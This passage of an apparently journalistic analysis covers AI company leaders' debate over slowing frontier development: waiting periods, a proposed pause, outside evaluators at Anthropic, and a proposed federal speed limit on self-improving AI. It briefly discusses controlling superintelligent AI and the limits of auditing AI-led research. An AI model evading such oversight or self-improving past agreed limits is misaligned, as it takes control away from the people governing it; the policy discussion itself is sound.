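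He replies that tighter controls on chips could hold Chinese developers back and lengthen the American lead, and that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The AI Futures Project's estimates support the second point for modest measures. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, well within the American lead.

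Lifland doubts that modest measures are enough. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead could last. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

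The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. If it takes several months, American developers could slow down by themselves. If it takes ten years, no agreement among Altman, Amodei and Musk could provide enough time, and the decision would be up to governments. So far the American and Chinese governments have taken only small steps, such as a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September.

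### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell when the next pretraining run would have started without the delay. Companies often postpone training for technical reasons and could describe an ordinary postponement as caution. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but its rivals have to decide whether to believe that the delay was a precaution.

Anthropic's answer is to publish more information and let evaluators verify it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. A limit on self-improving AI would need a figure like this. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the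 ratings behind the estimate, so outsiders need to check the method as well as the result.

By late November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic. With enough access, they could confirm that a training run had not begun, or that researchers were not using a new model during its 14-day wait. They would find it harder to confirm what the company would have done otherwise. If they found a breach, they could only report it, which would embarrass the company and might drive away customers or staff but would not stop a training run.

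### Asking for a law

Amodei's second essay proposes a federal law with five parts: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and broader powers to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would be the 60-to-90-day wait, which a qualified agency could lengthen. He had proposed in the summer that the government be able to block risky models, and under this law that power would cover training and internal use as well as releases.

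A law would solve most of the problems that the leaders could not. It could carry penalties, and it would bind companies whose leaders never agreed to slow down. A company that slows down because the law requires it has not conspired with its rivals. Antitrust law also largely leaves companies free to lobby together, so the leaders can ask Congress for a limit that they could not safely agree on in private.

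Rival leaders would have to agree on what to ask for. OpenAI's limits would apply at certain levels of capability, and Anthropic's waiting period after each major advance. The AI Futures Project prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland warns that deciding when a model is too dangerous will involve disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He would still rather the government made them than the companies selling the models.

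Amodei can draft a bill and test parts of it at his own company, which gives legislators some evidence that a waiting period is workable. He cannot make Congress pass it or Trump sign it. Lotz reported in late November that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. But Trump has resisted new safety rules, and his administration blacklisted Anthropic in March. Huang, who sells chips to nearly all the competing developers, sat beside Trump at the signing of the accord.
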